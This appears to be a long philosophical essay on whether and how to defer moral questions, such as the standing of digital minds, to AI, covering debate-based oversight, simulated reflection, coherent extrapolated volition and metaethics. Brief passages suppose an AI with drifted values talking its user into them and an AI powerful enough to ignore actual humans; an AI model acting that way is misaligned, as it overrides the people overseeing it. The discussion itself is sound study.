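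The plan depends on good method carrying over from one kind of question to the other. Suppose that developers train 100 such AIs, that their skill at each kind of question follows a bell curve, and that the correlation between the two skills is *r*. On average, the winner on checkable questions will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on those questions. Its expected skill at uncheckable ones, relative to the mean, is

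*r* × 2.5 standard deviations.

If *r* is 0.8, this is 2 standard deviations, which would put the winner ahead of about 98% of the AIs. If *r* is 0.1, it is only 0.25 standard deviations, which would put the winner ahead of about 60%. Nobody can measure *r* directly without already knowing which AIs answered the uncheckable questions correctly.

There is some reason to think that *r* is fairly high. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may just extend good conceptual reasoning, along with logic, attention to the evidence and habits such as preferring simple theories, which have worked well elsewhere. Someone put a similar idea to Dai, noting that he was good at programming and cryptography as well as philosophy, and guessed that intelligence and careful thinking explained all three. Dai replied that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people, most of whom are not particularly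 good philosophers. He thought that good philosophical intuitions might also be necessary, but couldn't say what they consist of. His impression of his colleagues is weak evidence, though it fits the MoReBench finding that models' scores in mathematics and science didn't predict how well they reasoned about moral dilemmas.

People sometimes know things they can't check. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that stars still exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see. A reader objected that we know this from physics, not from pure thought. Well-tested laws imply that the edge of the visible universe is only the limit from which light can reach us, and that nothing special happens to a star that crosses it. So a checkable theory can support an uncheckable claim that it implies. A well-tested theory of the mind might similarly imply a lot about which programs have experiences,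 but it is hard to see what tested theory would imply how many votes their copies should get.

The tests also can't distinguish between two AIs that use the same rules for science but different rules for ethics. One might treat the intuition that pain is bad as evidence, while the other might dismiss it as a side effect of evolution. They would get the same scores in physics but could give opposite advice about digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that moral knowledge may depend on having the right starting intuitions, though he hopes that training a superintelligence might produce these too. For example, a superintelligence could avoid neglecting the scale of a problem, which humans do because we can't picture large numbers.

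He says that if this plan can't give us good philosophy, it is hard to see how we could be sure that anything else had. A reader thought this was too pessimistic, because we can adjust for the differences we know of between science and philosophy, and we can also ask whether an AI's rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to supplement the tests with philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. This is sensible, but the reader pointed out that someone still has to decide which answers to label as right. The developers therefore need philosophical judgment after all, though perhaps less than the graders on the ladder do.

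### Simulated people and simulated civilizations

Some proposals leave the philosophy to humans but put them in better conditions. In 2018 Dai suggested an AI whose final goal refers to what a group of idealized humans would want after reflecting. They would be computer copies of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. Dai suspected that simulating them would take too much computing power, so he proposed also giving the AI a hint that, for the time being, it can serve its final goal by learning from actual humans. If actual humans later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to ignore them and work out directly what the idealized humans would want.

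One commenter said he would often trust people who are really in a strange situation more than simulated people who reason about it from a safe distance. Another replied that the simulated people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and the first commenter agreed. But the simulated people might realize they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, or they might look after themselves instead of the people they were modeled on.

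A third reader distrusted reflection in general because a grand theory might lead someone to kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling might stop them. Dai asked him to imagine a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings have evolved by accident. Dai then asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down, and whether it would matter if the game were saved first with no plan to resume it, or if an identical copy were running on the same machine. Gut feelings didn't develop in response to cases like this, and leaving the game running isn't a safe default, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai later decided that instinct and explicit reasoning should act as safety checks on each other, which is one reason to simulate whole people and not just their arguments.

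The hybrid approach is most vulnerable while the AI still depends on actual humans. The AI bases its beliefs about the idealized humans largely on observing actual ones, so it may not be able to tell when corruption has begun. The approach also inherits the problem of choosing whose brains to copy.

Dai has since proposed simulating whole civilizations. He imagined someone with an obedient AI and a huge amount of computing power, but neither the person nor the AI is very good at philosophy. In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the scenario, you ask your AI about ethics, and it says that all that matters is minimizing suffering. You then discover that by "suffering" it basically means training loss, a measure of a model's errors during training. You want to ask more questions, but you are afraid that it will talk you into its view.

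An older idea is to have the AI predict what you would conclude if you were smarter and had more time. Dai thought he might be too corrupted or biased to serve as the starting point. He would instead simulate a diverse range of civilizations, so that they don't all fall into the same traps, and see what their philosophers conclude. Kokotajlo asked why an AI that could pick out good reasoning from these civilizations couldn't do the reasoning itself. Dai explained that nobody would read the arguments at first. The results would go into a secure database, from which simple programs would gather statistics. These might include the share of civilizations that believe they have solved ethics, how many groups the solutions fall into, and which kinds of civilization favor which solution. People could use these patterns to decide which arguments were safe and promising enough to read.

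The statistics would depend on which civilizations the AI chose to run. Suppose that 90% of civilizations descended from social animals conclude that copies count separately, but only 20% of those descended from solitary animals do. If the AI runs equal numbers of each kind, 55% of all civilizations accept the conclusion. If it runs nine social civilizations for every solitary one, 83% do. The overall share is therefore not very informative, but the difference between the two groups could be very useful, because it would suggest that our own view of copies is partly due to our ancestry.

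One skeptic doubted that a civilization wise enough to know it was bad at philosophy, and coordinated enough to keep anyone from handing control to an AI, would still need this plan. Dai answered that even a very competent civilization would want the extra check, since thousands or millions of simulations would use very few resources compared with a universe wasted through philosophical error. But this comparison includes only the computing resources. The simulations' inhabitants would be digital minds, and their histories might include as many wars and famines as ours. People would have to decide what they owe to digital minds before running the simulations, even though that is one of the questions the simulations are meant to help answer.

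### Debate between AIs

Debate is one of the main methods of scalable oversight. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. Each AI is rewarded for convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Geoffrey Irving proposed AI debate in a 2018 paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei. He describes it as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation. Ana, for example, could never read a full map of the arguments, objections and replies about her digital assistants. In a debate, the two AIs choose which branch of the map to follow, so she reads only ten arguments in a ten-round debate. If both AIs debate well, she should reach the same verdict as someone who had evaluated the whole map.

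Researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges hadn't read. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges did significantly better after hearing a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. But the experiment covered only one subject, and a story contains facts that settle the question. A debater can expose an opponent's lie about the plot by quoting the right passage, but has no such passage to quote in a debate about the moral standing of copies.

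At the end of the chosen branch, the judge still has to make a judgment. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents the human as a function

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*,

which takes a question from *X* and returns a probability distribution over the answers in *Y*. A larger procedure *M* consults this function, and the whole system *M*(*H*) has to be safe. If people's answers are merely noisy, *M* can ask often enough for the errors to average out. If people are consistently wrong about, say, whether two identical pains are worse than one, asking more often only makes *M* more certain of the mistake. Irving accepts that systematic human bias can break the computation before anybody trains the debaters, although some designs may withstand some kinds of bias. He gives a case close to home, since many organizations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research, and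 people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Dai's picture of philosophy as an endless exchange of objections and replies creates another problem. Suppose a debate about copies stops after five rounds, on an argument that seems decisive. It might have been refuted in a sixth round and rescued in a seventh. More rounds help, but if no fixed number settles every philosophical question, no debate format does either. The debater who speaks last could even choose an argument that takes one more round to refute than the rules allow.

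In 2018 Dai had a similar worry about several approaches to alignment. Computer scientists rank certain problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. Dai feared that these alignment approaches would mostly speed up work resembling problems low in this ranking, while philosophy might resemble problems high in it or beyond it. AI could then help with simpler questions and leave philosophy further behind.

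An advocate of debate told Dai that people could get by with imperfect theories, just as Newton's physics is wrong but still works in a large range of cases. Dai objected that nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories are right, and that an adversary could exploit their errors. The advocate answered that people can have some idea of a theory's limits before they have a better theory, since the limits of Newton's physics began to appear long before it was replaced. A debater could point out that an argument uses a theory of rational decision outside the cases where people have reason to trust it, and the judge could decline to answer. This is a good suggestion for questions that can wait, but for many questions about digital minds, the debate would end without a verdict, and the engineers building them might go ahead anyway.

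### What agreement between methods would show

No single proposal is very reassuring, so Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several and trusting them where they converge. He argues that if very different methods gave similar answers, that would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. One commenter who discussed similar ideas with Dai expects strong convergence, because AI would make test sets, forecasting and cross-examination easy enough to apply to every question, including philosophical ones. Dai said he hadn't seen the idea in enough detail to judge it, and that many new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out.

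Agreement between the methods is strong evidence only if they wouldn't all make the same mistake. Suppose each method alone has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when every method gives it. In the last column, there is a 50% chance that something in the shared training data determines every method's answer.

| Number of methods that agree | If their errors are independent | If shared data may determine the answer |
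|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

When methods share data, agreement among ten of them is less convincing than agreement among three, because ten independent methods would rarely all agree and the shared data is almost certainly the cause. The numbers are invented, but these proposals do face this danger. The AIs on the ladder, Shulman's competing AIs and the debaters would probably all learn from much the same human writing, and they might inherit its assumptions about what kinds of beings matter. Brain copies would also share our evolutionary history. Giving two models different rules of reasoning doesn't make them independent if they learned their moral intuitions from the same books.

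Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence if developers made the methods different, for example by training some models on writing from separate traditions or keeping philosophical texts out of the training data. Simulated civilizations with different biology and history might be the most independent, but they are the most expensive and morally doubtful option. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two methods give opposite answers about copies, at least one is wrong or the question has no single answer, and either way people have a reason not to act yet.

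In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimates a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI able to find the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't say when this might happen or how likely developers are to do it. He also thinks AIs that fell short would probably still be closer to the right answers than humans are. He therefore argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and for letting their values change as they reflect.

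People would need a way to tell moral progress from drift before they could decide that such an AI had passed its tests. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs could invent better schemes than anyone has thought of. But he admits that the AIs might be unable to design such a scheme unless they can already answer questions whose answers nobody can verify.

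## What "correct reflection" means on different metaethical views

Whether a change in an AI's values is progress or drift depends on what moral claims are about. For a moral realist, values progress when they get closer to a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. An anti-realist needs another standard for judging new values better than old ones. The best-known proposal in AI alignment, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, is roughly that an act is right if human reasoning would approve of it under better conditions.

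### Rightness as the result of a calculation

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky compares rightness to an arithmetic property. Suppose your brain automatically labeled every group of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five, without your knowing how. A group of 17 objects would seem to have something in common with a group of 2. The remainder isn't a physical property like electric charge, but there is a definite way to calculate it, so it is true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3.

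He thinks "should" works similarly. In a simple machine that only saves children, it would mean "leads to a child living". In a human it stands for an enormous calculation about who survives, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. The calculation also includes the arguments that would sway us if we heard them, so we can be wrong about what is right. We couldn't make murder right by coming to approve of it, because our approval wouldn't change the calculation. None of this requires a moral fact outside human values.

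Yudkowsky regards our present values as an approximation to those we would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Counting 17 objects gives the same result in any order, but one reader doubted that moral arguments work this way, even for a single person. A person's mood, or the order in which she heard the arguments, might determine which ones she came to trust. If so, the extrapolation might not give one answer about what we owe digital minds.

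### How an AI would extrapolate what people want

An AI could try to carry out such a calculation and act on the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Other extrapolations are much longer. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know what code he would want a powerful AI to run. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different versions of Fred would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of those versions.

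Yudkowsky proposed that an AI extrapolate the volitions of all humanity, including how people would influence each other as they learned, and act where their wishes agreed. He described three ways the result could be unreliable:

- **Spread:** the AI can't predict what a person would want, or the answer depends on chance.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one.
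- **Distance:** the person would find the result hard to understand, even with an explanation.

A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to do something than to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. By the same reasoning, it might stop a company from deleting digital minds but not create billions more itself. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut down safely.

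Within days Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in the rules on agreement, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace them. He wanted the first extrapolation mainly to find out what process people would prefer instead.

### Where a standard of good reasoning enters

Fred's beliefs about the boxes are better if they are right about which one contains the diamond. But Yudkowsky also wants to know what people would want if they "thought faster" and "were more the people we wished we were", and answering that requires a standard of good reasoning.

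He uses "thought faster" to include thinking smarter. In his example, you have an elaborate plan for getting a banana with ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought you would find a simpler one. You can test both plans by trying to get the banana. But if you spent the week thinking about whether copies of a digital mind count separately, you might only find better excuses for your first answer. An AI that simulated this week would need some way to tell insight from rationalization, or it would have to accept whatever you concluded.

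To explain the second phrase, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though Fred says he wants to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky would count this hope and disregard the wish to kill. Most people would agree, but partly because they already think the hope is better than the hatred. If Fred instead felt compassion for digital minds and wished he didn't, because he considered it childish, a rule that always favors desires about what sort of person to be would remove his compassion.

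Yudkowsky knew that the choice of process mattered, since someone could replace a person with a potted plant, interpret its waving leaves, and call this extrapolating the person's volition. Programmers therefore have to start with a process that already works fairly well and use it to find a better one. He accepted that different starting processes might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, as long as we ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But people who disagree about what digital minds deserve will also disagree about what counts as a nice place to live.

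As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He recognized that a judge from the America of 1800 might be horrified by interracial marriage in the America of 2000 and veto the whole future. To know when a veto was mistaken, we would have to know what the judge would think after further reflection, which is what the AI was supposed to work out in the first place.

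### Choosing how to idealize a person

The rule for improving a person's actual attitudes before they count is an idealization procedure. Carlsmith examines the problem of choosing one in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He calls the general view "idealizing subjectivism". If *a* stands for a person's actual attitudes and *I* for the procedure, the view is that

*x* is valuable for the person if and only if, and because, *I*(*a*) favors *x*.

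Idealizing subjectivists hold that things are valuable because ideal reasoners would value them. A realist can also believe that ideal reasoners would value the right things, but thinks those things are right independently of the reasoners, just as the temperature is independent of the thermometer that measures it. For an idealizing subjectivist, the right answer is by definition whatever the idealized procedure produces, so nobody can test the procedure by comparing its results with the right answer.

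Human values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, so improving some of them may change the others. The problem would be simple for a robot with "maximize paperclips" written in one place in its code, because engineers could improve its knowledge and intelligence and leave the goal alone.

Philosophers have found several problems with treating full information, or knowing all the facts, as a neutral improvement. David Velleman argued that the same facts can move a person differently depending on whether she meets them as statistics, pictures or a story, and that no one presentation is correct. Ana's AI had this difficulty when it described her 10,000 assistants. David Sobel pointed out that to compare two lives properly you would need to know what each is like from the inside, but living one changes how you would experience the other. Connie Rosati questioned why someone so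 altered by the information should have authority over what is good for you.

Carlsmith illustrates the last worry with "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says are something like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe. But an altruist might reasonably refuse to read a novel that turns every reader into an egoist, even though she would think it had shown her the truth if she read it.

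People could choose a procedure based on their present preferences about how to reflect, but these preferences often conflict and may vary with the weather or with what someone had for breakfast. Some people would choose to stop learning early and keep their false beliefs. Most of us would say that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed, but then we are idealizing them before we have settled how to idealize people. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

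A procedure also isn't correct just because the people who have gone through it approve of it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of you thought for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step, you could still ask why you didn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

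### Two populations and two procedures

A worked example shows how a small difference between procedures can reverse an important decision. Suppose engineers can create one of two populations of digital minds. X has a million members, each with a welfare of 100. Z has a billion, each with a welfare of 1, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The totals are

X: 1,000,000 × 100 = 100 million

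Z: 1,000,000,000 × 1 = 1 billion.

If we accept the simple principle that more total welfare is always better, Z is better. Many people still judge that X is better, because life in Z is barely worth living. They could keep this judgment by adopting a principle that counts only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 10, X scores 1,000,000 × 90 = 90 million and Z scores 1,000,000,000 × (−9) = −9 billion. But this principle requires somebody to choose an extra number, the threshold. It also implies that adding someone with a welfare of 5 makes the world worse, even though that person would be glad to be alive.

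In reflective equilibrium, people weigh a principle's simplicity against its fit with judgments about cases. As a crude model, suppose they score each principle by

score = *w* × fit + (1 − *w*) × simplicity,

where *w* is the weight they give to cases. The numbers for fit and simplicity in the table are invented.

| Principle | Fit | Simplicity | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
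| Total welfare (favors Z) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Welfare above a threshold (favors X) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The engineers should create Z if *w* is below about 0.56 and X if it is above. Preferring simple principles doesn't guarantee Z, because maximizing average welfare is also a simple principle, and the average is 100 in X and only 1 in Z. But under that principle, adding people in slightly milder agony to a world where everyone is in agony would count as an improvement. Anyone who rejects the principle for this reason is relying on a judgment about a case.

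A moral realist can say that the correct value of *w* is the one that would lead people to the moral truth most reliably, though the realist may have no way to find it. An anti-realist who thinks one value is correct needs a different explanation of what makes it correct. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion, similar to Shulman's plan, that we use whatever balance works in physics or mathematics. But scientists may do well by favoring simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple. If there is no independent truth about X and Z, this is no reason to favor simplicity in ethics.

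Reflecting on the choice of *w* may not help. Someone who trusts cases will think that a procedure leading to Z must have gone wrong, while someone who trusts simple principles will think the same of a procedure that needs an arbitrary threshold. Each will become more confident in the standard they started with. Suppose that every round of reflection doubles the distance between *w* and 0.56. After five rounds, a person who started at 0.55 would be at 0.24 and one who started at 0.57 would be at 0.88, and both would feel that reflection had confirmed their view.

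Different procedures may still agree about a lot. Every procedure in this model prefers a million minds at 100 to the same number at 1. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, and he suggests that we may be able to tolerate disagreement about the rest. An AI could therefore use reflection to rule out terrible outcomes even if it couldn't rank all the good ones. But the procedures disagree about X and Z, and the choice between them is the sort that people want to defer.

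### Six possibilities

Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) describes six views about what reflection could discover. He found all six plausible and wasn't confident in any. The table lists each view with its consequences for deferral, which Dai didn't spell out.

| Alternative, with Dai's label | What deferral would have to track | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values (realist and internalist). | These facts | Becoming, or building, one of the rare minds that never find them |
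| 2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can find them motivating, but they also keep other values of their own (realist and externalist). | These facts, despite the pull of other motives | Missing the truth, or finding it and acting on something else |
| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn conflicting emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences (relativist). | The right method for doing this | Reaching stable values by a wrong method |
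| 4. There is no right method, but each person's reflection leads to one result (subjectivist). | The result of each person's own reflection | Cutting the reflection short, or imposing someone else's result |
| 5. Reflection can lead the same person to different results, although there are still facts about rationality (moral anti-realist). | No single result, only a range of them | Ending outside the range, if it has clear limits |
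| 6. There are no facts about what anyone should value or about what is rational (normative anti-realist). | Only standards that people happen to adopt | Falling short of those standards |

The objection from metaphilosophical uncertainty is strongest on the third alternative, where a right method exists but nobody knows what it is. Dai confirmed to a commenter that, on this view, someone could reflect incorrectly, reach a stable reflective equilibrium, and end up with values that were wrong for them. He took the view seriously because he thought it would be strange if there were facts about what it is to be rational but none about how a confused creature could become rational.

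Deferral is easiest on the first alternative, since most civilizations that last long enough find the truth. On the fourth, people mainly need time and protection from manipulation. On the fifth, two equally careful reflections might reach different conclusions without a mistake in either. In Dai's example, the result depends on whether you drank a cup of coffee before you began. Deferring the question would then mean leaving the answer to such accidents, unless people had some reason to prefer one starting point.

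Dai thought that Yudkowsky's position was closest to the third alternative or perhaps the fourth, and Yudkowsky seems to have agreed in the comments. Another commenter proposed adding the possibility that there is nothing all intelligent beings should value, but that most humans would share the same values once they had made them consistent. This possibility is especially important for AI, because a long reflection among humans could then reach agreement, while an AI that reflected from its own starting point might reach different values without making any error in reasoning.

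### When an anti-realist should defer

Someone who rejects moral realism can still have good reasons to defer. Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism in a series of essays, thinks anti-realists can be uncertain about their values in a straightforward sense, because they may not know what they would endorse if they reflected in conditions and by methods they trusted. Deferring to a future self makes sense if you expect her to have reflected in that way and you want her conclusions to count.

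Suppose Ana has no settled view about her digital assistants, but she expects five years of research to reveal a lot about whether they have experiences. She has good reason to keep them and decide later. If she is already sure that she would never delete a mind that might be conscious, she has less reason to leave the question open. And if her future view would depend mostly on which friends she happened to make in those five years, waiting wouldn't reveal what she really values, and she would still have to make up her own mind.

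Carlsmith similarly thinks that people can't always treat their idealized selves as an authority to obey, and must sometimes create their values by choosing. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

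A commenter on the essay suggested moving in small steps. People would first imagine a version of themselves free from obvious dangers, such as extinction and destructive conflict, and let that version choose the next improvement, so nobody would have to define a perfect procedure in advance. The commenter admitted that even the first step could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and that this is clearer in groups, where early changes can shift who has power. Carlsmith thought the approach was reasonable.

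These answers work better for one person than for a civilization. Ana may be entitled to decide what sort of person to become, and nobody else has to live by her decision. A company that gives a powerful AI an idealization procedure is making this choice for everyone. It can't justify a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6 by saying that values are partly a matter of personal choice, because most people affected didn't choose.

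### Building a metaethical theory into AI

Dai asked Carlsmith whether idealizing subjectivism might be only an "interim" theory, useful until people work out what morality really is. By analogy, it might once have been useful to say that you should believe whatever an idealized version of you would believe about mathematics, but this is a poor account of mathematics now that people have more direct ones.

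Carlsmith once saw some appeal in the interim view because reflection seems sensible on several theories. If there are moral truths and ideal reasoners always find them, reflection leads to the truth. If ideal reasoners don't always find them, reflection is still the best anyone can do. And if our reflective attitudes determine what is valuable for us, reflection can't fail to find it. But he came to doubt that "just do your idealization procedure" is a well-defined instruction. He also thought metaethical questions affect ordinary moral ones in too many ways for people to stay neutral about metaethics so easily.

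Dai also asked whether an idealized self should live in a society where people still use morality to attack rivals and gain status, as well as to cooperate. Carlsmith said that this, like everything else about the procedure, was ultimately up to the person. He usually imagines a ghost of himself outside society, who has little use for signaling. Dai saw no reason to idealize himself in that way unless it was a fact that he should.

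Carlsmith and Dai also disagree about how to treat a theory that leaves an important question unanswered. Carlsmith rejects strong forms of moral realism partly because realists have no good explanation of how people could come to know moral truths that are not part of the natural world. Dai considers this only weak evidence against realism, since there may be an explanation that humans aren't smart enough to have found. Dai therefore remains uncertain among the six alternatives, while Carlsmith has largely ruled out the first two, at least in the form he thinks most realists want.

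In November 2025 Dai asked AI researchers not to "roll their own" metaethics. The phrase comes from a rule in cryptography against relying on a cipher you invented yourself. Cryptographers learn caution when other people break their ciphers, but nobody can refute a metaethical theory as decisively, so its inventor may never lose confidence in it.

Dai worries that an AI design can be safe on one metaethical theory and disastrous on another. If moral realism is true, he thinks aligning AI with human values would be pointless, because the AI should find and follow the moral truth instead. If realism is false, an AI designed to do this could be a disaster. If noncognitivism is true, people can't be mistaken about their values, so they don't need an AI to help them think about what they value. But if they can be mistaken, an AI that never helped them think about their values might faithfully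 carry out their worst moral errors. Dai suspects that many researchers build noncognitivism into their designs without noticing, because they ignore the question of how people should think about their values.

One commenter asked whether this advice applied to anyone who believes that morality is subjective. In academic philosophy, someone can hold that view without any opinion about how an AI should work out what people value. Dai said his warning covered any philosophical idea that AI safety depends on. He argued that if people didn't know whose theory was right, they would want everyone to be less confident in their own. If six companies each built a different one of his alternatives into their AI systems, at least five of them would be wrong.

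A company that took this advice could build an AI that kept all six alternatives open, avoided irreversible actions and protected people while they reflected. That would be a sensible start under most of the alternatives. But if the fifth is true, how the AI first presents the question of X and Z could determine which population people eventually choose.

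## Whether one can reject moral realism and still believe in correct reasoning

Dai's fifth alternative denies that there are facts about what anyone should value but accepts facts about what is rational. Many people who worry about metaphilosophical uncertainty hold some version of this combination. They don't believe in an independent moral truth, yet they fear that people or AI systems will do philosophy incorrectly. A critic can confront them with a dilemma:

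1. Either some ways of doing philosophy are correct regardless of who endorses them, or none are.
2. If some are, there are standards that apply to people whatever their attitudes, and it is hard to see why morality shouldn't include such standards too.
3. If none are, reflection can't depart from the correct method, so it is unclear what it could miss.

An anti-realist would then have to give up either anti-realism or the objection. Dai can avoid this choice because he is uncertain about all six alternatives, and moral realists can accept correct standards in both philosophy and morality. But anti-realism is popular among the people best placed to act on the objection. One commenter told Dai that prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, approach philosophy almost exclusively as anti-realists.

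### Whether there may be no correct way to do philosophy

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, suggested in a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that there may be no correct metaphilosophy.

Leahy still wanted to call some philosophy good. He compared it to the algorithms engineers use to train neural networks. No algorithm is best for every network, but some are better than others at solving the problems people care about. Another commenter objected that nobody can say which problems people care about without assuming a metaphilosophy, so "good" would mean no more than a made-up word like "glorxnag". Leahy readily granted that the set of problems might be arbitrary.

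His comparison works when people can tell whether they have solved a problem. An engineer can measure a network's errors and choose the algorithm that reduces them fastest. Ana has no such measure when she wonders whether to delete her 10,000 assistants, and she wants philosophy partly to help her decide what would count as a solution.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause vast suffering, replied that this would make the work more urgent, since people would have to choose their methods before delegating. He didn't think mainstream work on intent alignment addressed this. Leahy agreed that the position was reasonable.

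DiGiovanni's point is easiest to see in decision theory. Suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the AI treats its choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, then taking only that box is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

If the AI considers only what its choice can cause, it should take both boxes, because the million dollars is already there or not and the other box always adds $1,000. An AI that follows either rule can do the arithmetic perfectly. If one rule is correct, a more intelligent AI might discover which, but if neither is, more intelligence need not change which rule the AI follows.

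DiGiovanni therefore suggests that people may need to align an AI's decision theory with their own goals. Otherwise, an AI that sincerely tried to help them might take risks they would consider reckless, even if those risks were reasonable by its own standards. At a minimum, they could tell it to be cautious about such difficult problems, though they would need to understand the problems well enough to guide it.

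This answers part of the dilemma. Even if no method is correct, people can prefer some methods to others, and they can lose the ones they prefer.

Dai seems to want more than this. He told another commenter that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy, and he cited the popularity of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers. He was mainly interested in how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, not in how people actually do it. But if there is no attitude-independent fact about how many boxes to take, those philosophers may just be following a different standard, and their choice is evidence of bad reasoning only if Dai's standard applies to them too.

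### Whether the denial of correctness undermines itself

A commenter described philosophy as mainly a source of coherent stories that help people create shared meaning and motivation. Dai agreed that it is partly this. But he said that if it were only this, philosophical questions would have no true or false answers, so the commenter's own view of philosophy couldn't be true either.

The commenter answered that a philosophical text is good if it is internally coherent and fits with science and with other texts the philosopher selects, and that anything else that made it convincing would be a matter for neuropsychology. Dai replied that before anyone invented logic, someone could have said the same about mathematical proofs. He also thought that the commenter's claim was objectively true or false, no matter which texts anyone compared it with.

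Dai made a similar argument in response to someone who thought that the choice between values is probably arbitrary where the world gives us no feedback on them. He asked what feedback from the world could support that view, and compared the position to logical positivism, which seemed to fail its own test.

The argument refutes this claim:

*N*: No philosophical claim is true.

*N* is itself a philosophical claim, so if it is true, it isn't true. But an anti-realist can accept a weaker claim instead:

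*M*: No way of doing philosophy is correct regardless of who endorses it.

*M* is about methods and leaves open whether philosophical claims can be true. It can therefore be true without contradicting itself, just as someone can truly say that no rule of etiquette binds everyone without proposing a new rule of etiquette. Defenders of *M* have to argue from standards their listeners already accept, but so does anyone who wants to persuade someone.

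Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point that is harder to avoid. Suppose moral facts are only facts about what we would value under ideal conditions. Nobody can verify this theory by experiment, so anyone who claims to know it must think people can know some philosophical truths they can't verify. He adds that whether God exists doesn't depend on our attitudes.

So a confident moral anti-realist should probably accept that some philosophical questions have attitude-independent answers, but these need not include moral questions. Someone can think that whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and still think that what Ana owes her assistants depends on what people care about.

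### Reasons for belief and moral reasons

Academic philosophers have argued at length about whether objective standards for belief require objective standards for morality. Terence Cuneo (2007) defends the connection in *The Normative Web*. He uses the term "epistemic facts" for facts about what people have reason to believe, and his central argument is short:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
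2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo means moral facts of the kind that realists believe in. He supports the first premise by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that make people doubt moral facts. For example, if tests strongly suggest that Ana's assistants feel pain, she has reason to believe that they do, even if she would rather not. This is puzzling in the same way as the claim that she has reason to spare them even if she doesn't care about them. Cuneo also thinks that epistemic facts are hard to deny, because someone who claims that there are no reasons for belief either contradicts themselves by offering reasons to believe it or gives nobody a reason to agree.

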